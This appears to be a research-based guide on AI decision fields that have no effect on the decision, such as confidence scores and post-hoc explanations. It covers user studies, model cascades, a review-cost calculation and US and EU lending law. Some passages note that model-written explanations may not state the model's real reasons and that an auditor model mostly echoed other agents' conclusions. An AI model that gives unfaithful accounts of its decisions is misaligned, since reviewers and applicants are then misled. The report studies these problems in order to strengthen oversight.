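Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. People's estimates for these responses were better calibrated and better at identifying wrong answers, so the same hedges become useful if a system ties them to that probability. As in the census experiment, knowing when to doubt the AI didn't make people's own answers more accurate. They agreed with the model on 82% of multiple-choice questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's original answers.

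### When the explanation made no difference

Some experiments find that explanations have little effect on reviewers. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most careful of these. Its 208 participants each saw eight factual claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict of true or false, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that participants could open. They could use the verdict or choose to do more research. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

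One group got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The third, a kind of placebo group, got a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty score.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | Restatement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Correct verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Average confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
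| People who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, on their confidence or on their trust. However, the share of wrong verdicts that people used was 4 percentage points higher with a verdict explanation than with the restatement. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 12 points, even if we treat every response as independent. A bank with an equivalence margin of 5 points therefore couldn't conclude that explanations are harmless.

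People who got an explanation were much less likely to read all the evidence. This did no detectable harm here, perhaps because the evidence was a click away on the same screen. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to sources. Replacing evidence with an explanation could be riskier for a loan officer who has to open another program to see the payslips.

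The displayed certainty made a clearer difference. People used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, and they were slightly more confident in their own decisions when certainty was high. But the high and low scores belonged to different claims, only four at each level, so something else about those claims could have influenced people. Showing the same claims with different scores would have isolated the effect of the score.

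This study is also a chapter in Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. It used Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and the hedging experiments used even older models. People's reactions to a phrase like "I'm not sure" probably don't depend much on which model wrote it. But their general trust in AI may have changed since then, so the size of these effects needs to be measured again.

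Other studies found similar null results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that AI advice made people slightly more confident in their decisions, but adding explanations didn't increase their confidence further. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) found in two studies of predictive policing that no type of explanation made people better at trusting the system when they should. One type raised people's reported trust in the first study, but not in the second.

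By contrast, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that trust scores rose significantly from baseline after people received an explanation, whether it was rules, a picture or ordinary language. Familiarity scores also rose, so part of the increase in trust may come from people having used the system for longer. The study measured trust with a questionnaire, whereas Warren and colleagues measured what people did. An explanation could make people like a system more without changing how often they follow it.

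### Were the fields inert?

The researchers in these experiments weren't studying inert fields, but most of the fields they showed people were inert for the AI's decision:

| Experiment | Could changing the field have changed the AI's decision? |
|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues, diet app | No. The app had no working algorithm, and its recommendations were fixed in advance |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani, bail | No. They wrote the explanations after building the model |
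| Zhang and colleagues, income | No. The score came from the same probabilities as the AI's guess |
| Li and colleagues, city photos | Apparently not. The scores differed between groups while the AI's accuracy stayed at 70% |
| Steyvers and colleagues, second experiment | No. The model wrote the hedge after settling on its answer |
| Warren and colleagues, fact-checking | No. The model wrote its verdict before the explanation and did not use the certainty score to choose it |

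There is fairly direct evidence that a confidence score with no effect on an AI's decision can make people accept that decision when it is wrong. The evidence about explanations is mixed and often comes from questionnaires. None of these experiments included a matching field that did affect the decision, so they can't show whether people would treat the two differently.

The second kind of error seems to be untested. No participants in these experiments were asked what the AI would have decided if the field had been different. In the nearest method, people use a model's explanation to predict its decisions after the case, rather than the field, is changed.

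Some indirect evidence suggests that the error is common. Eight of the ten people given placebo explanations felt they had understood how the diet app processed their data, though it hadn't processed any. The law students treated a list of rules as a list of what the bail model used. One participant in the fact-checking study wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." The AI had written those explanations after its verdicts, and the participant had no way to know whether they described its reasons correctly.

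An experiment like that of Warren and colleagues could easily include a direct test. After each claim, the researchers could ask participants whether the verdict would have been the same with a different explanation or a different certainty score. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the correct answer was always yes for both fields.

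## Choosing what to do with a field that has no effect

Leaving an inert field where it is can do harm, because reviewers respond to confidence scores that had no effect on the AI's decision. A company that finds one has four options:

| Option | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Make a decision depend on the field | The field helps tell right decisions from wrong ones, but nothing acts on it |
| Replace it with a better measure | Something should act on uncertainty, but this field is a poor guide to it |
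| Label it as a report made after the decision | People find it useful, and nobody intended it to affect the decision |
| Remove it | It contains no useful information, or it misleads its readers more than it helps them |

A removal test alone isn't enough to decide what to do with a field that has no effect, because it doesn't measure how much information the field contains. The second hypothetical bank never used its confidence scores, but they separated riskier decisions from safer ones, so deleting the field would have removed a useful warning.

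### Making a decision depend on the field

The simplest way to use a confidence value is to set a threshold in ordinary code and send every case below it to a person or a stronger model. Code is also more reliable than instructing the model to apply the threshold. The models in RiskEval did not follow an instruction to abstain when their confidence was too low, but applying the threshold in code improved the scores of all ten.

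Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested such a system for Khan Academy, an education organization whose chatbot asks high-school students to explain their maths answers. The data were 2,100 judgments of whether a student's explanation met a particular criterion, each also made by three experts. A small model wrote a brief reason, then its judgment, then its confidence from 0 to 100. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a larger model's judgment replaced the small one's if the confidence was below the threshold. Because the confidence came last, it can't have influenced the small model's judgment, but it determined whether that judgment was used.

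Burleigh had every model judge all the cases in advance, then simulated the cascade at each threshold from 1 to 99. Burleigh then chose the cheapest threshold that kept agreement with the experts within 0.02 of the larger model's, or the most accurate threshold if none did. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano, then GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then Pro |
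|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the small model's confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Different confidence values it used | 13 | 36 | 3 |
| Threshold | 77 | 80 | 99 |
| Cases sent to the larger model | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Agreement, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Agreement, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Agreement, larger model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Cost saved compared with the larger model | 76% | 49% | 81% |
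| Median response time saved | 61% | 64% | 82% |

Gemini Flash-Lite's confidence scores varied too little to work well. Nearly all were close to 100, and its cascade was the only one that did worse than the larger model by more than chance would explain. Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence scores limits how well a cascade can work.

The figures support a weaker version of that conclusion. Sending 13% of cases to Gemini Pro closed about 60% of the gap between the small and large models, while the Claude cascade closed about 53% of its gap. The Claude cascade ended up closer to its larger model mostly because Haiku was already nearly as good as Opus. The main drawback of flat scores is that they leave little room to adjust how many cases are sent. Even the highest threshold Burleigh tried sent only 13%, so there was almost no way to improve accuracy by sending more.

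Burleigh found no detectable loss for the Claude and GPT cascades, but failing to detect a loss does not establish equivalence. The 95% interval for the Claude cascade runs from −0.039 to +0.005, so the loss could be almost twice the 0.02 that Burleigh was willing to accept. The GPT interval, −0.020 to +0.005, is just within that limit.

Opus agreed only moderately with the experts on the 139 cases that Haiku passed to it (0.471, compared with Haiku's 0.211). A stronger model that reads the same loan file may also do poorly on the cases a smaller model passes on, whereas a loan officer can telephone an employer. The Claude cascade cut the cost of 1,000 judgments from $9.49 to about $2.30, which matters to a company that makes millions of them but is a small saving for a bank if one wrong loan decision costs hundreds of dollars. In that case, the bank should probably run the larger model on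 every application and use the threshold to decide when to involve a person.

### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Suppose each wrong decision costs the second bank $500, a review costs $90, and loan officers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they review without spoiling any right ones. A review is worth its cost if:

chance of error > review cost / (share corrected × cost of an error)

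Here that is 90 / (0.8 × 500), or 22.5%. The bank's error rates were 40% at a score of 60, 20% at 80 and 10% at 90, so it should review only the cases scored 60. The totals for its 1,000 cases confirm this:

| Cases reviewed | Reviews | Wrong decisions left | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 210 | $0 | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Scores below 80 | 200 | 146 | $18,000 | $73,000 | **$91,000** |
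| Scores below 90 | 700 | 66 | $63,000 | $33,000 | $96,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 42 | $90,000 | $21,000 | $111,000 |

Without the score, the bank would do best to review no cases, because reviewing a random case costs $90 and saves $84 on average. The score is worth $14,000 per 1,000 cases, the difference between the best total with it and the best total without it. A score unrelated to errors would be worth nothing by this measure, even if it looked plausible.

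The answer depends on what a review costs and how often officers correct wrong decisions. If a review cost $60, the bank should review every case scored below 90. If officers corrected fewer than 45% of the wrong decisions they saw, even the cases scored 60 wouldn't be worth reviewing. Since people often accept an AI's wrong advice, the bank should measure how often its officers correct it rather than assume a rate. It should also use separate costs for wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and count the right decisions that officers overturn.

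The calculation uses measured error rates, so it works even if the scores are badly calibrated. But the bank needs past cases where the right decision is known, and it should check the threshold on different cases from the ones it used to choose the threshold. When Burleigh did this, the results barely changed.

### Replacing the field with a better measure

If the score can't separate right decisions from wrong ones, no threshold will make it useful. The bank could keep the gate but base it on a different measure. The usual candidates are token probability and agreement across repeated samples. To measure agreement, the bank would run the same application several times and count how often the decision comes out the same.

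| Measure | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Often flat or too high |
| Token probability | Almost none | Some providers don't supply it, and after a written explanation it may mostly reflect that explanation |
| Agreement across repeated samples | One full call per extra sample | Misses any mistake the model makes every time |

The choice may depend on what the provider offers. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's interface doesn't provide token probabilities and that OpenAI turns them off when GPT-5.4 reasons. Agreement between repeated samples can be measured with any provider, but at the prices in the cascade study, ten samples from Claude Haiku would cost about $16.40 per 1,000 cases, more than a single call to Opus for each case. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If seven of them are "decline", the true rate could be from about 40%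 to 90%.

The evidence doesn't establish whether token probabilities or stated confidence is the better measure in general. Burleigh cites a benchmark of eight methods in which a measure based on token probabilities beat stated confidence, but the models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and stated confidence has improved in newer models. In Kumaran's experiments, asking for a confidence rating would have added little to what token probabilities already showed, though those models answered without reasoning first.

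For agents that work through many steps, all of these measures should be compared with a simple baseline. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task. For the bank, the equivalent baseline might be the size of the loan or the number of missing documents. If a count of missing documents finds errors as well as the model's confidence does, the bank should use the count, because it is easier to explain and won't change when the model does.

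Calibration is a poor basis for choosing between measures. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how systems use uncertainty, discusses evidence that well-calibrated methods can still struggle to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The bank should test every candidate measure on the same past cases, find the best threshold for each, and compare their total costs, including the cost of obtaining each measure.

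### Labelling or removing it

Some fields were never meant to affect a decision. A summary of the main facts may help a loan officer find information in a file even if the model wrote it after making its decision. The bank can keep such a field and label it with a note such as "The model wrote this summary after choosing 'decline'. The summary did not affect that choice."

The label has to name the decision that the field doesn't affect. At the first bank, the label "this score has no effect" would be false, because the routing code uses the score. A label on an explanation also shouldn't suggest that the explanation is wrong.

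A label may not change what people believe, just as Lakkaraju and Bastani's warning didn't stop most of their law students from trusting the biased bail model. The bank should try the label on its loan officers and ask them whether a different score would have changed the decision. The label has failed if they answer wrongly as often as they did without it.

It is better to remove a field that contains only boilerplate, such as a limitations field with the same sentence in every record. This shortens the record and removes a source of false reassurance. But a bank that stops collecting a field can't check old decisions against it later. No longer asking the model for the field may also change its decisions, even if the field's value never affected them. The bank can avoid both problems by hiding the field from the officer's screen but still requesting and storing it.

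A field can also help one reader and harm another. An auditor is there to provide a second opinion, but the auditor model in the simulated supply chain mostly repeated the agents' conclusion. That is a reason to withhold the conclusion from the auditor, though an engineer who has to start repairs still needs it. However, withholding it lowered the auditor's accuracy in most of the tests where the agents were right.

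One compromise is to ask the auditor for a verdict from the observations alone, then show it the agents' conclusion and ask again, storing both answers. If the first verdict matches the conclusion, that is some evidence the agents were right. A match is much weaker evidence when the auditor has already seen their answer. This approach requires an extra call, and a company would need to test it on past faults to learn whether the second verdicts are any better.

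### What US law requires of stated reasons

A company may have less freedom with an explanation than with a confidence score. The US requirement that a lender's reasons describe the factors it actually considered belongs to Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details that bear on a system with more than one stage:

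- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed.
- If scoring leaves an application in a "gray band" and the lender refuses it after a further assessment based on judgment, the reasons must come from both stages.
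- If the lender had enough information to decide despite a missing document, it can't give the incomplete application as the reason.

These requirements still stood in late 2026. A rule that took effect on July 21 changed other parts of Regulation B, including how it treats lending practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Neither the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, nor the consumer-law organization NCLC lists the notice requirements among the main changes. The CFPB has archived its circular on these notices, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), but the commentary itself contains the accuracy requirement.

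The commentary doesn't mention language models or confidence scores, so applying it to a field with no effect requires inference. A confidence score with no effect doesn't break these rules by itself. An explanation written after the decision isn't automatically unlawful either, because it may be accurate. But a bank that copies the explanation into refusal letters without testing it has no good reason to believe it names the real factors. Giving "no payslips on file" as the reason is also risky if the model declined the application because of the applicant's debts.

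A new threshold might change which reasons the bank has to give. If low-confidence applications go to an officer who refuses them, the arrangement resembles the gray band, and the letter may have to cover both the model's factors and the officer's. The bank should settle this with its lawyers before it introduces the threshold.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats assessing loan applications as a high-risk use, as Euronews (2025) reported. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, contains three relevant articles:

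| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The company using the system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with correct and clear instructions |
| 14, human oversight | The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, watch for their own over-reliance on it, and override it |
| 86, explanation | Someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the company using the system for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

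Articles 13 and 14 don't yet apply to loan screening. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on July 27, postponed their start for this category by more than a year, to December 2, 2027. A private bank's system already in service by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It was originally August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the new regulation doesn't list the article among the delayed provisions. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are delayed, so a court might have to decide whether an applicant can use the right before December 2027. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

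Other EU law often does, through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the case behind *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The score the assessment company later disclosed to her indicated very good credit. The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that the disclosed information didn't match the profiling behind the refusal.

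The Court of Justice ruled that people in her position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this. If the Austrian court confirms that the two results differed, the company has to explain the difference. If the company claims trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

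The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can measure this by altering the application and running it again, as in the tests of explanations. Asking the model to write another explanation isn't a reliable way to find out.

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone, so it is more clearly relevant to the bank's automatic letters than to cases a loan officer decides. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

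None of this EU law requires every field to affect a decision, but presenting a field as having an effect it lacks is likely to be a problem. A bank that answers an applicant's request with an explanation unrelated to the refusal hasn't described the procedure it applied. Once Articles 13 and 14 apply, instructions that call an unused score a safeguard would be hard to reconcile with the duty to give correct information, and staff who believed them would misinterpret the output. Labeling the field accurately would help with both problems.

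### Keeping a test record

Whatever the company chooses, it should write down what it tested, because the result may not survive the next update. Here is an invented record for the second bank after it adds the threshold from the cost calculation:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Field | Confidence, 0 to 100, which the model writes after the decision |
| Decision tested | Whether the letter goes out automatically |
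| Intended effect | Scores below 80 go to a loan officer |
| Readers | Routing code; loan officer |
| Test run | Shuffled the scores among 1,000 records and reran every later step |
| Result | Routing changed in 318 cases, compared with 0 when rerun unchanged |
| Scores in use | 20% below 80; none missing |
| Date | December 1, 2026 |
| Versions | Model, serving software, prompt and schema |
| Retest | After any change to those versions or to the readers, after adding a new loan type, if the share below 80 leaves the range 15% to 25%, and otherwise every six months |

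The record needs a separate row or page for each decision tested. The "Intended effect" entry lets a later auditor tell a broken gate from a field that the designers meant to ignore. If a test finds no effect, the result should include the interval and the equivalence margin.

The software version belongs there because an update to Ollama changed the confidence score for identical probabilities. The prompt belongs there too, because rewording it can change the scores. Burleigh recommends testing different wordings before relying on a confidence field. A retest after a model update should repeat the cost calculation as well as the shuffle. If the new model gave scores at random, the code would still follow them, so the shuffle would show that the gate works even though officers were reviewing the wrong cases.
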